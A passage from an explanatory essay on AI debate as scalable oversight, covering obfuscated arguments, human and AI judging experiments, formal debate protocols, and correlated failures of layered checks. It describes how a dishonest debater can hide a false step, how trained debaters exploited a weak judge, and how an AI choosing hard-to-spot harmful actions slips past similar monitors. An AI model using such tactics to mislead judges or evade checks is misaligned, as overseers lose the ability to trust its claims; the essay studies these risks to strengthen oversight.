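The rules grew much as TLS did, with one patch for each failure, and some of these problems came from earlier patches. The endless repetition was possible only because the new format let debaters choose what to discuss next, which also made ambiguity more damaging. Barnes and colleagues also suspected that cross-examination could make training unstable because it left the game without an equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither side would want to change.

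Neither report gives the judges' accuracy under each set of rules. The team gave up statistical comparisons to revise the rules faster. We therefore know which problem each rule addressed, but not how much each one helped.

### Obfuscated arguments

The last problem on the team's list had no solution. Suppose a dishonest debater supports a false conclusion with a 100-step argument. The conclusion follows only if every step is true, and one is false. Both debaters know the conclusion is false, perhaps because they know a different route to the right answer, but neither can tell which step is wrong.

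The honest debater has to choose one step for the judge to examine. With no clue as to which of the 100 steps is false, the debater has a 1 in 100 chance of choosing it. If the debater chooses any other step, the judge finds it sound and the liar wins.

Splitting the argument in half, as in the example with primes, doesn't help. Bob knew which half contained the error, but here the honest debater has to guess at every split, so the chance of ending at the false step is still 1 in 100. If the judge examines k steps, the chance rises to k/100, so finding the flaw nine times out of ten requires checking 90 steps.

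The honest debater could instead tell the judge that one of the 100 steps is wrong and that each has a 1% chance of being the wrong one. But a dishonest debater can say the same about a sound argument of 100 steps. If the judge accepts this objection, they will reject true conclusions that need long arguments, and if they dismiss it, they will accept false ones.

Checking a single step hardly separates the two cases. Suppose the judge initially thinks the argument is equally likely to be sound or to contain one false step, examines a random step and finds nothing wrong. The probability that the argument is sound becomes

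1 / (1 + 0.99) ≈ 50.25%

which is almost exactly where it started.

Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with a very large number that quick tests show is not prime, although nobody knew its factors. A dishonest debater can claim that it has no factors below some value and none above it. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false but can't say which without finding out where the factors are. Barnes and Christiano didn't expect this example to fool a judge, because the honest proof looks so different from the dishonest one. They couldn't find such a difference in their physics debates, where honest arguments could also be long and fail because of one mistake.

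#### Why the added rules did not help

The fixed format makes the debaters settle on one step, but the honest debater still doesn't know which one to choose. Cross-examination catches debaters who change their story, but the dishonest debater here doesn't need to change theirs. Scoring by probabilities lets the honest debater say that a step is only 99% likely to be true, but the judge then has to distinguish 99% from certainty in an unfamiliar subject. Barnes and Christiano thought expecting such precision was probably unreasonable.

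The judge could check all 100 steps, but then there would be little point in having a debate, and the judge might still reach the wrong verdict by making a mistake along the way. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) explains that each additional check protects against false claims but adds another chance of rejecting a true one. If mistakes are independent, a judge who wrongly rejects one sound step in a hundred would accept a sound 100-step argument only 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37% of the time. The paper also cites a 2020 experiment in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges' ratings of single steps varied widely, and the combined verdict was unreliable.

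Some long arguments can be checked safely by sampling. If an argument has 100 steps and its conclusion is false only when at least 20 of them are wrong, then checking ten of the steps at random will find an error at least 90% of the time when the conclusion is false. If a single wrong step makes the conclusion false and there are no other errors, the same check finds it 10% of the time. The risk of accepting a false conclusion therefore depends more on how few errors can make it false than on the argument's length.

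*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, from 2024, restates the problem formally and also concludes that the honest side may have to check every step. Researchers have since designed protocols to avoid this problem. It is less clear how often it would arise in practice. Barnes and Christiano believed they could construct obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they were studying. In the discussion under their article, however, they said they hadn't systematically asked other experts to look for the flaws.

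The simple game of 2018 already had the problem of obfuscated arguments, so the added rules did not cause it. In free-text debates, a liar had so many easier tactics that obfuscated arguments were less clearly useful. The rules removed some of those tactics, which made this harder problem visible.

### Debates about a hidden text, 2022 to 2024

Later researchers measured accuracy, and most of them used QuALITY, a set of hard reading-comprehension questions about long stories. The debaters can read the story, but the judge can read little or none of it. This imitates the oversight of an AI that knows more than its judge.

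In early trials, debates of one or two turns did not improve accuracy. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) then reported a positive result with human debaters, most from New York University's debate team. It compared debate with "consultancy", in which a single expert defends an answer that is wrong half the time. Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. When GPT-4 replaced the human experts, judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies, which is no real difference. GPT-4 often repeated quotations and seldom engaged with its opponent's points.

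Longer debates may explain the better result, since the judges could continue for as many rounds as they liked, with a small penalty to their score. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports that Michael and colleagues gave two further reasons for the difference from the early trials, which were that their judges could not see any of the story and could ask questions. Because all three conditions changed at once, it is unclear which of them mattered.

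In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) found that debates between AI models helped judges answer questions more accurately. They used GPT-4-Turbo as the debater, generated up to 16 versions of each argument and kept the most persuasive. A program marked which quotations came from the story being debated.

| Help given to the judge | AI judge correct | Human judge correct |
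|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate, three rounds | 76% | 88% |

More persuasive debaters made judges more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made them less accurate. This is encouraging, because training would make the systems more persuasive. But the debaters' only advantage was access to the story, and a genuine quotation can often settle a question about a story.

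Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested debate on nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and science questions, with AI models as judges. Debate beat consultancy on all of them. When a text was hidden from the judge, debate also beat the judge answering alone, but it did not beat a judge who could read the text. On the other tasks, debate had little or no advantage over the judge answering alone. Kenton and colleagues warned that consultancy is probably easy to beat, because the consultant is made to argue for the wrong answer half of the time.

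### The trials of 2025 and 2026

Recent trials have moved to questions on which judges already have opinions. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19. Debate raised their accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy lowered it from 61.4% to 60.0%. Among people with mainstream views, consultancy lowered accuracy from 63.4% to 55.9%.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known scientific and technological developments for three rounds. The experimenters arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false belief about the topic. Debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy made no significant difference. The improvement is large, but the judges started below the 50% expected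 from guessing and finished not far above it.

Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. Both were already right most of the time, so debate had fewer errors to correct. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Elasky and colleagues in which debate helped only when the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. Stronger models have since replaced all of these judges, and it is unclear whether the newer models would gain more or less from debate.

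Researchers have also begun to use debate for training, its original purpose. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* reports that judges were more accurate when the debaters had been trained this way. Carro and colleagues summarise two studies from 2026. In the first, Wells and colleagues found that training with a weaker AI judge improved accuracy in mathematics, but that the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses. In the second, Kenton and colleagues found that debate training led to less reward hacking (scoring well without doing what the trainers wanted) than a standard method that relies on AI feedback.

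*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes a 2025 comparison of four oversight games. Debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in skill between the supervisor and the system being supervised, but all four games became less reliable as that system grew stronger.

### More rounds, more rules or more participants

These experiments allow a rough test of whether more elaborate debates work better. In the table, "participants" includes both a second debater and extra judges.

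| Experiment | More rounds | Added rules or aids | More participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irving and colleagues | Two more pixels added 3.7 to 14.7 points | Naming the digit first added 14.5 to 25.5 points | Not tested |
| Barnes and colleagues | No accuracy figures | No accuracy figures | No accuracy figures |
| Michael and colleagues | Judges chose the length, so not tested | Not tested | A second human expert added 10 points; a second AI expert added none |
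| Khan and colleagues | No gain from up to six; weaker judges got worse after two | Verified quotations helped; questions from the judge did not | A second debater helped; a majority of three votes by one AI judge added 4 points, and further votes nothing |
| Kenton and colleagues | Little effect | Worked examples and written reasoning for the judge had little effect | A second debater helped on every task; extra judges not reported |
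| Carro and colleagues | Always three, so not tested | The same throughout, so not tested | Panels with weighted votes helped people but not AI judges |

More rounds clearly helped only in the image game, where each one gave the judge a new fact that nobody could fake. In a debate about a text, another round also gives the dishonest side more room to persuade. But debates can be too short. In a third of the wrong verdicts that Michael and colleagues examined, the judge had stopped after one round or immediately after switching sides, before anyone could reply. They suggested requiring an extra round in such cases but did not test this.

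The rules that helped most were restrictions. Requiring debaters to name a digit first stops them from changing their story, and verifying their quotations stops them from inventing evidence. Khan and colleagues also found that AI judges were more accurate when they saw only quotations than when they saw quotations and the debaters' own arguments. The simpler debate did better, at least where the answer was somewhere in a text. This resembles IPsec, where removing one bad setting would have achieved more than any addition.

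Different incentives may also help. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes a procedure in which AI systems work together, instead of trying to win, to reduce a disagreement to simple points that the judge can verify. It reports that judges' accuracy rose by 12.9% on average. The method still breaks a large dispute into small ones, so it would need its own test against obfuscated arguments.

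There is little evidence that extra judges help. In the study by Carro and colleagues, human accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3% with weighted voting, a gain of 19.5 points compared with 16.3 for single judges, so most of the gain probably came from the debate rather than the voting. Discussion among judges could even do harm in panels of similar judges, where correct minorities switched to the wrong answer more often than incorrect minorities switched to the right one. The reverse was true in diverse panels.

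None of these later trials was designed to test obfuscated arguments, and most kept debates short, which left little room for them. Debates averaged about 1,000 words in the study by Michael and colleagues, and were limited to 900 words by Khan and colleagues and about 600 by Carro and colleagues. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) points out that trials of AI oversight have mostly measured whether the judge reached the right verdict, and far less often whether the judge found the actual error. It provides flawed solutions in medicine, mathematics, law and other subjects, many with the errors marked by experts, which would let researchers measure both.

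## 2023 to 2026: debate protocols with mathematical guarantees

The 2018 proof that debate can settle very hard questions assumed debaters with unlimited computing power. Real AI systems have limited computing power, which is why obfuscated arguments are a problem for them. Since 2023, theorists have proposed protocols with guarantees that hold for such debaters.

Complexity theorists already knew how to check a very long computation with little effort, even one carried out by an untrusted party. But their methods need an exact mathematical description of every step, and nobody has one for human judgement. The new protocols therefore treat human judgement as a black box, which anyone can question without seeing how it reaches its answers.

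### Writing out every step, 2023

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) starts with tasks that people could check for themselves given enough time. Everyone first agrees on a procedure, such as a set of written instructions. One debater, Alice, carries it out one step at a time and writes everything down. The other, Bob, may stop the debate at any step he disputes. The judge then checks only that step, and Alice wins if it is right. If Bob never objects, Alice's answer stands.

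"Doubly efficient" means that the debaters' work is limited as well as the judge's. An honest debater needs little more effort than the task itself takes, even against a dishonest opponent with unlimited computing power. In the simplest version, the number of human judgements stays the same however long the procedure is.

Obfuscated arguments don't arise here because Alice has to break every difficult claim into steps small enough for a person to check, and Bob can redo each one. However, somebody has to write out the whole argument, and some conclusions may have no written argument that people could follow, even with unlimited patience.

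People also disagree, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed a version for judgements that vary. Their example is a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn, which must leave out any study with a clear flaw in its methods. Alice leaves one out and estimates that three quarters of people would agree that it is flawed. If Bob objects, the judge asks human raters, and Alice wins if the share who agree is close enough to her estimate.

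Small errors could still add up. If Alice's estimates are all slightly wrong in the same direction, a long procedure may give the wrong answer although no single step looks wrong. The theorem therefore assumes that the procedure is K-Lipschitz, which means that

change in the chance of a "yes" < K × largest change in any one judgement

If K is 2 and no judgement shifts by more than one percentage point, the final chance of a "yes" shifts by less than two points.

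Under this assumption, an honest Alice defending a true claim wins at least 60% of the time, and a dishonest Alice defending a false one wins at most 40%. If the debate were repeated about 130 times, the majority result would be right about 99% of the time.

The number of human judgements grows with K². Every procedure meets the condition for some K, but for a fragile one K may be as large as the number of steps, in which case the protocol saves no human judgements. With the constants in the paper, the judge collects 192 × (150K)² × log 100 answers about the disputed step, which is about 20 million even for K = 1. Constants in such proofs are often much larger than necessary, but a constant number of judgements can still be too many to collect in practice.

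### What the Lean proof covers

This theorem also has a proof in Lean. According to *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization*, a page in Reservoir, Lean's package index, the proof covers the protocol's correctness, meaning that the honest side wins often enough, but not how much memory the parties need. It also measures time only by the number of questions to the black box, so it does not limit the debaters' other work.

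In the paper, Alice and Bob generate each random number jointly, and each contributes a part that the other can't predict. The Lean version takes its random numbers from an outside source, so it would not reveal a fault in the joint method. The constants also differ, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues advise readers to trust the ones in Lean.

The two versions also define a Lipschitz procedure differently. Both definitions fix one way of judging and measure how much the result could change under another. The paper takes the largest change over all possible inputs, while the Lean version does this for each input separately. Suppose the review procedure is stable for caffeine but fragile for green tea, where the studies split almost evenly. The large K needed for green tea applies to caffeine as well under the paper's definition, but each topic has its own K under Lean's. The Lean theorem therefore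 assumes less, which makes it slightly stronger.

One step of the protocol takes only eight lines of Lean. In *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result*, Irving (2023) called the theorem "fairly simple" and the paper "just a baby step". The proof depends on Lean, which had the 2026 bugs discussed earlier, but the proof's assumptions are a greater worry. For example, it assumes that the debaters can accurately predict how people would judge each step, which no proof checker can confirm.

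### Putting probabilities on subclaims, 2025

Debate was originally appealing largely because the debaters could go straight to the disputed part of a huge argument, and writing everything out gives up much of that advantage. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, restored it by giving the two sides different roles. Alice is the prover and Bob is the estimator. Bob starts by estimating the probability that the main claim is true. Each round then has four steps.

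1. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right.
2. Alice splits the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob gives the probability that each subclaim is true. If these new probabilities imply a different figure for the current claim, Alice gains points for having predicted the direction of the difference, or loses points for having predicted the opposite.
4. Alice picks one subclaim, and the next round is about that.

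In the last round, human judgement replaces Bob's new probabilities. The points at stake grow each round, so an honest Alice who catches Bob late can recover everything she lost earlier.

In the earlier example of a 100-step argument with one wrong step that neither side can locate, Bob no longer has to find it. He can say that exactly one step is wrong and that each has a 99% chance of being right. Alice has to pick a step and say which way his number is off. If she says it is too low, she gains 0.01 when the step is right and loses 0.99 when it is wrong. She can't tell the steps apart either, so on average she gains

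0.99 × 0.01 − 0.01 × 0.99 = 0

A dishonest Bob can use the same tactic against a sound argument of 100 steps. He can say that the conclusion is certainly false while being only one percentage point off on each step, which leaves an honest Alice very little to win. The protocol therefore works well only if she can find a stable argument. An argument is ρ-stable if errors of at most ε in the probabilities of the subclaims cause an error of at most ρε in the probability of the main claim. For a chain of 100 essential steps, ρ is 100. It is much lower for a claim that rests on many pieces of evidence, most of which could fail only if something were badly wrong.

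#### An average-case guarantee

If Alice is honest, knows the answer to every subclaim and has a stable argument, she can secure a particular average score however Bob plays. If she often lies, Bob has a strategy that holds her below that score, even if her arguments are unstable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore describe stability as necessary for usefulness but not for safety.

This safety holds on average over a collection of questions, so Alice may still get away with a lie on some of them. Bob's winning strategy also depends on Alice's. In game theory this is a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other responds. In training, this order means updating Bob several times for every update to Alice.

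The proof shows that a good strategy for Bob exists, but nobody can run the procedure it uses to construct that strategy, because the procedure needs the true answers. The strategy's size also includes a factor of 2³ᑫ for q subclaims, or about a billion for ten subclaims, so Alice can split a claim into only a few parts at a time.

The main theorem in an earlier preprint contained an error that came from the preprint's definition of stability. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed it, and a corrected version appeared in July 2026. The original definition required ρ to be below 1, so that errors shrank on the way from the subclaims to the main claim, but the corrected definition lets them grow. With d rounds, training may need on the order of ρᵈ debates before it gets a useful signal.

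#### The exchange with Barnes

Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) presented the protocol in *Prover-Estimator Debate* on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. Beth Barnes, who co-wrote the 2020 account of obfuscated arguments, replied that the technical work was impressive but should not greatly change anyone's view of whether such arguments are a problem. Barnes also called the paper's title "a bit misleading".

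Barnes did not think the protocol solved the examples from 2020. Barnes explained that the original problem was to tell sound long arguments from obfuscated ones, and that a judge who stays safe by rejecting both has not solved it. Barnes also pointed out that the stability condition excludes any argument in which errors can accumulate, such as a mathematical proof that needs every step.

Irving agreed. Jacob Pfau, another researcher in the discussion, thought the result should still matter to most people who had worried about obfuscation, because they might not have realised that obfuscation threatened only usefulness. That seems fair, since a protocol that refuses to answer is much less dangerous than one that rewards lies. But the result doesn't show how many true answers have stable arguments, and Brown-Cohen and Irving said they had not resolved this.

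There is a proof that stable arguments exist wherever there is enough independent evidence, but the protocol does not check whether the evidence is independent. Ten studies that all rely on the same faulty data amount to one piece of evidence, and treating them as independent here affects safety as well as usefulness.

Irving's answers to two other questions on the forum revealed further assumptions. One reader asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. Irving answered that the two must have similar knowledge and ability, and that the guarantee fails if Alice is a much stronger or very different model. Another reader asked about human judges with a consistent bias, and Irving acknowledged that such bias could defeat the scheme.

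Irving also said that experiments since 2020 had been too weak to detect obfuscated arguments. Barnes wanted trials with well-trained judges who study each case closely, and wanted the standard for success to be very high reliability instead of a significant improvement over a baseline.

### Measuring how fragile an argument is, October 2026

The three researchers who corrected the theorem then worked with Brown-Cohen on a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), Bob only has to measure how easily wrong subclaims could overturn the conclusion.

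1. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and says whether each is true. Under a rule that everyone has accepted, such as a majority vote, these answers must support her claim.
2. Bob calculates the argument's sensitivity. If it is above an agreed limit ρ, Alice loses.
3. Otherwise Bob picks a subclaim at random, using probabilities that come from the same calculation, and the next round is about that.
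4. At the lowest level, a person judges the subclaim. Alice wins if her answer was right.

Suppose a claim counts as true if most of 99 published papers support it, and Alice says that 66 do. If the claim is false, at most 49 papers support it, so Alice is wrong about at least 17 of her 66. If Bob picks one of the 66 at random, he has at least a 17 in 66 chance of picking one she is wrong about. The sensitivity is 66/17, or about 4. If Alice instead says that 50 papers support the claim, one mistake is enough to overturn it, and the sensitivity is 50.

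| Papers said to support the claim, out of 99 | Wrong answers needed to overturn it | Sensitivity | Sensitivity cubed, for three levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 50 | 2.0 | 8 |
| 80 | 31 | 2.6 | 17 |
| 66 | 17 | 3.9 | 59 |
| 55 | 6 | 9.2 | 770 |
| 50 | 1 | 50 | 125,000 |

For rules other than a majority vote, Bob gives each subclaim i a weight tᵢ of zero or more. In any set of subclaims that would overturn the conclusion if Alice's answers to them were all wrong, the weights must add up to at least 1. The sensitivity is the smallest total that satisfies this:

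sensitivity = min Σ tᵢ, with Σ tᵢ ≥ 1 over every such set

Bob picks subclaim i with probability equal to its weight tᵢ divided by the total weight. If Alice's conclusion is false, correcting all her wrong answers would overturn it, so her wrong answers have a combined weight of at least 1. Bob's chance of picking one of them is therefore at least 1 divided by the sensitivity. In the example above, each of the 66 papers gets a weight of 1/17 and the others get zero.

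Mathematicians had already studied this quantity, which they call fractional block sensitivity, for other reasons. It equals ρ in the corrected definition of stability.

#### Three levels of papers

Now suppose checking each paper means checking 99 subclaims, and checking each of those means checking 99 more. The full tree has 99³ = 970,299 subclaims at the bottom. With a limit of 4 at each level, Bob catches a lie with a probability of at least 1/4³ = 1/64 per run, and each run needs one human judgement. The judge therefore needs about 64 judgements times a logarithmic factor that depends on how certain the judge wants to be. A 99% chance of catching the lie takes 293 runs.

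This guarantee holds for every question, not just on average. An honest Alice who stays within the limit always wins, so a single loss proves that she lied. Honest play is also a dominant strategy, so each side can follow it without knowing how the other will play. Li and colleagues expect this to make training more stable, but they haven't tested it.

Bob no longer needs to know which subclaims are false or estimate how likely each one is to be true. In the majority example, an ordinary program with a source of random numbers could replace him, although for complicated rules the number of sets to consider may be enormous.

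But a true claim with 50 supporters among 99 papers fails the test if the limit is 4. The judges could raise the limit to 50, but three levels would then require 125,000 judgements before counting the logarithmic factor. For an argument in which every step is essential, the sensitivity equals the number of steps, so Barnes's objection also applies here.

#### Why nobody can do much better

Li and colleagues proved that this number of human judgments is close to the minimum. Their proof considers a checker that sees the whole tree, can talk to Alice freely and may put m questions to human judges. The bottom-level questions are all different, and every split has a sensitivity of at least ρ. However the checker chooses its questions, there is a set of bottom-level answers that would change the correct conclusion if they were different, and the checker has at most an m/ρᵈ chance of asking about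 any of them. When m is much smaller than ρᵈ, the checker would probably miss the change.

A checker that is right with probability 1 − δ in both cases therefore needs

m ≥ (1 − 2δ)ρᵈ

The lower bound is 63 questions for 99% reliability with three levels and a sensitivity of 4, while the protocol uses 293. The bound includes Bob's questions as well as the judge's. It would not apply if the debaters or the judge could use some known structure in human judgement, and Li and colleagues conclude that better protocols will have to use such structure.

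The protocol also treats the judge's answer as correct by definition. If the judge instead made a random mistake in 1% of checks, an honest Alice would have about a 95% chance of losing at least once in 293 runs. The judge could allow a few losses, but a liar might lose only about 2.5% of runs, so distinguishing a liar from an honest Alice would take well over a thousand runs.

### Proofs from a single AI, July 2026

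A few months before this protocol appeared, *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) proposed doing without the second debater. The paper objected that debate needs two systems of equal ability, the right incentives for both, and one that tells the truth. It replaced these assumptions about the AI systems with an assumption about the task.

Their main assumption is robustness. A procedure is ε-robust if its result stays the same when up to a fraction ε of the human judgements it uses are wrong. The most efficient version has four steps.

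1. The AI carries out the procedure and records every question about human judgement, with the answer.
2. It sends the verifier a hash of the record, which prevents it from changing the record later.
3. It proves by a standard cryptographic method that a record with this hash leads to the claimed result.
4. The verifier picks 2/ε entries at random and asks people whether the answers are right.

For a procedure that can tolerate 5% wrong answers, the verifier checks 40 entries, even if the record contains a million. If more than 5% of the answers are wrong, the chance of missing them all is at most 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13%. The verifier can repeat the process to reduce that chance. The guarantee assumes that the AI can't break the cryptography. Chen and colleagues also give versions that are secure against unlimited computing power, but these need more communication and more checks.

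Robustness and low sensitivity are closely related. In the example with 66 supporting papers out of 99, sampling uniformly from all the papers gives at least a 17 in 99 chance (about 1 in 5.8) of finding a wrong answer. Bob's chance under the October protocol is about 1 in 3.9, because he looks only at the papers that could overturn the result.

Chen and colleagues also consider answers that come from a low-degree polynomial. Two different such polynomials agree at only a few points, so a comparison at one random point will almost certainly reveal a false record. A database can take this form, but human judgement fits it less naturally, because the random point will usually lie between the ordinary questions, where a person would have nothing to answer.

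Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. Earlier work by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan showed that no single-AI proof can cover all procedures that rely on a black box, because the verifier would have to check every answer in a fragile procedure. The 2023 debate protocol can handle some fragile procedures because Bob can point to the wrong step. Dropping Bob removes the need to trust his motives and ability, but it also means losing coverage of those procedures.

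The verifier must also have a description of the procedure. Chen and colleagues list as open problems which real oversight tasks are robust and how to handle tasks that people don't know how to do.

### An objection about learning, November 2026

All these results concern how well the debaters could play. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) object that although debate is meant for training, the theory has mostly ignored how the debaters would learn to play that well. They also argue that an AI's advantage over people will probably come more from what it has learned about the world than from raw computing power.

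In their model, the debaters receive a series of questions and don't know exactly how the judge decides. After each debate they see only the verdict. The proposer makes a mistake whenever its answer differs from the truth, but nobody tells it when this happens.

Lechner and colleagues constructed problems that opposing debaters can't learn to solve, although cooperating debaters can after a fixed number of mistakes. Conflict prevents learning in these problems because opposing debaters may choose arguments that reveal nothing about the judge, while cooperating debaters choose those that will reveal the most. Debate theory, however, usually treats conflict between the debaters as the source of safety.

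Each error by the judge can also lead to many mistakes by the debaters. In some problems, debaters who would otherwise make at most d mistakes will make a number proportional to d × k if the judge gets k debates wrong. With d = 20, ten wrong verdicts could lead to roughly 200 mistakes. In ordinary online learning, where the learner is normally shown the correct labels, k wrong labels would eventually add close to k mistakes.

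Lechner and colleagues constructed these worst cases deliberately, so the cases don't show that real training would fail. But the gap they identify is real, because the 2025 proof gives Bob a dominant strategy that nobody knows how to compute, and that strategy doesn't help a model that hasn't discovered it.

### Whether simpler rules brought stronger guarantees

| Protocol | Moves | Main assumption | Guarantee | Main limit |
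|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubly-efficient debate, 2023 | Alice writes out every step; Bob may challenge one | Small shifts in judgement don't add up (low K) | The honest side is more likely to win on each question | Needs the full argument in a form people could check |
| Prover-estimator debate, 2025 | Alice splits the claim; Bob gives probabilities | Alice has a stable argument | Frequent lying lowers Alice's average score | Average case only; Bob's strategy is hard to find |
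| Single-AI proof, July 2026 | The AI commits to a record; the verifier samples it | Robust procedure or low-degree source of answers | The verifier will probably catch a false result | Needs a known procedure |
| Sensitivity protocol, October 2026 | Alice splits the claim; Bob tests its sensitivity and samples | Alice has an argument with low sensitivity | One run catches any lie with probability of at least 1/ρᵈ | Rejects true claims whose arguments are fragile |

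Between 2025 and October 2026, the rules became simpler and the guarantees stronger for the same class of problems. Bob no longer has to estimate what is true, and the outcome is a win or a loss instead of a score that builds up over the rounds. The sequence as a whole doesn't show a steady trend. The 2023 protocol was already simple and worked on individual questions, while the 2025 protocol had more complicated rules and a weaker guarantee so that Alice didn't have to write everything out. The single-AI proof has one fewer participant than a debate but adds a good deal of cryptography, so the number of participants would be a poor measure of its complexity.

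The improvement of October 2026 came from recognising that stability was a quantity mathematicians already understood. This allowed both a simpler protocol and a better proof, so simplicity also doesn't seem to have caused the improvement. And researchers have little reason to publish a simpler protocol with a weaker guarantee, so we would expect simpler published protocols to have stronger guarantees even if simplicity and strength didn't usually go together.

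The error in the 2025 theorem is better evidence. It was in the protocol with the most elaborate scoring, and the central proof for its simpler successor takes about a page. This fits Saltzer and Schroeder's argument that simple designs are easier to review. But it is only one case, and the people who found the error were studying that protocol closely, which may matter more than its complexity.

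None of these papers reports an experiment, so they provide no evidence about failure in use. A protocol with a stronger theorem could fail more often if its assumptions are harder to meet. WPA2, for example, failed despite a correct proof. A direct test would train the same models under the 2025 and 2026 rules, using the same human judges and the same questions with known answers, and compare how often the models learned to lie.

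## 1986 to 2026: whether several checks fail together, in software and in AI oversight

The case for layered oversight starts with multiplying the checks' miss rates. If three checks each miss 10% of an AI system's harmful actions, and their misses are independent, all three miss only 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1% of those actions.

Now suppose that a tenth of each check's misses have one shared cause, such as a subject that none of the three understands. For that reason alone, 1% of harmful actions get past every check. Among the other 99%, each check misses 9 in 99, or 1 in 11, so the total is

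0.01 + 0.99 × (1/11)³ ≈ 1.07%

This is about eleven times the first figure. A fourth check with the same weakness would lower it only to 1.01%, and adding more such checks would never bring it below 1%. The benefit of adding layers therefore depends heavily on how often they fail together, which software engineers began measuring in the 1980s.

### Twenty-seven programs for one task

In N-version programming, several people separately write the same program from one specification. A computer runs all the versions and uses the majority result. The technique should be very reliable if the versions fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested whether they do in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

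Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two American universities each write a small anti-missile program, which decides from radar echoes whether to launch an interceptor. The program evaluates 15 conditions, such as whether a set of points fits inside a circle of a given size. They told the students not to discuss the work. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests. The sets differed so that the screening wouldn't filter out mistakes the programs shared. Knight and Leveson then ran all the programs on a million random inputs and compared their results with those of a trusted reference program.

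Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two inputs. If the programs had failed independently, there would have been about 127 joint failures, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026).

About half of the 45 faults involved more than one program. For example, four programs compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles. This is valid in exact arithmetic but goes wrong in borderline cases when a computer rounds its numbers.

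Voting still helped a good deal. The published counts imply that a single program failed 702 times on average, while a majority vote of three programs failed about 37 times, a reduction of about 19-fold. If the programs had failed independently, the vote would have failed about once, a reduction of more than 600-fold.

### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several former students criticized the result. They blamed it on a casual programming process and weak testing, and said that their own, more disciplined experiment had produced very few identical faults.

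Knight and Leveson answered their critics around 1990 in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. They pointed out that the UCLA group had counted identical faults in the code but had published no test of whether the programs failed on the same inputs. That test matters because different faults can make two programs fail together. Knight and Leveson also noted that their students' programs had failed less often than those in the UCLA studies that reported failure rates. A later NASA-led experiment with 20 programs from four universities reached the same conclusion as Knight and Leveson's, and one of the critics, John Kelly, had taken part in it.

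Knight and Leveson had the stronger argument about independence, since nobody had produced a measurement that supported the assumption. Their reply is partisan, though, and they chose which of the critics' words to quote. The critics' other claim, that stricter development would reduce joint failures, was still untested. Knight and Leveson concluded only that independence did not hold for this one problem, and did not call N-version programming useless.

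Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argued that testing cannot justify the assumption that failures are independent at very high levels of reliability. The usual standard for critical aircraft systems is at most one failure in a billion hours, and a single computer would take about 114,000 years to run that long.

### Shared difficulty

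Programs can fail together even if their authors have nothing in common, because some parts of a problem are hard for everybody. Knight and Leveson asked their students which parts had given them the most trouble, and the answers were surprisingly similar.

The three checks from the start of this section can illustrate the effect. Suppose that 80% of harmful actions are easy to spot and each check misses 2.5% of them, while the other 20% are hard to spot and each check misses 40%. Each check still misses 10% overall. Even if the checks share nothing except this difficulty, all three miss

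0.8 × 0.025³ + 0.2 × 0.4³ ≈ 1.3%

Now replace the third check with one that finds different things hard. It misses 12% of the actions that are easy for the others but only 2% of the hard ones, which is again 10% overall. Together the three now miss

0.8 × 0.025² × 0.12 + 0.2 × 0.4² × 0.02 ≈ 0.07%

This is better than independence. Engineers should therefore look for checks with different weaknesses, and a check that is mediocre on average may be worth adding if it catches problems the others tend to miss.

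Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini applied this kind of reasoning to security in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security* (2004). They argued that probability is still the right tool in security and that the lessons from reliability research carry over, despite the common objection that extra copies of a defence are useless against an attacker who can defeat them all in the same way. But an attacker does change the probabilities. In the example, an AI system that always chose the hard kind of action would get past the three similar checks 6.4% of the time and the mixed set 0.3% of the time.

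### The same experiment with AI programmers

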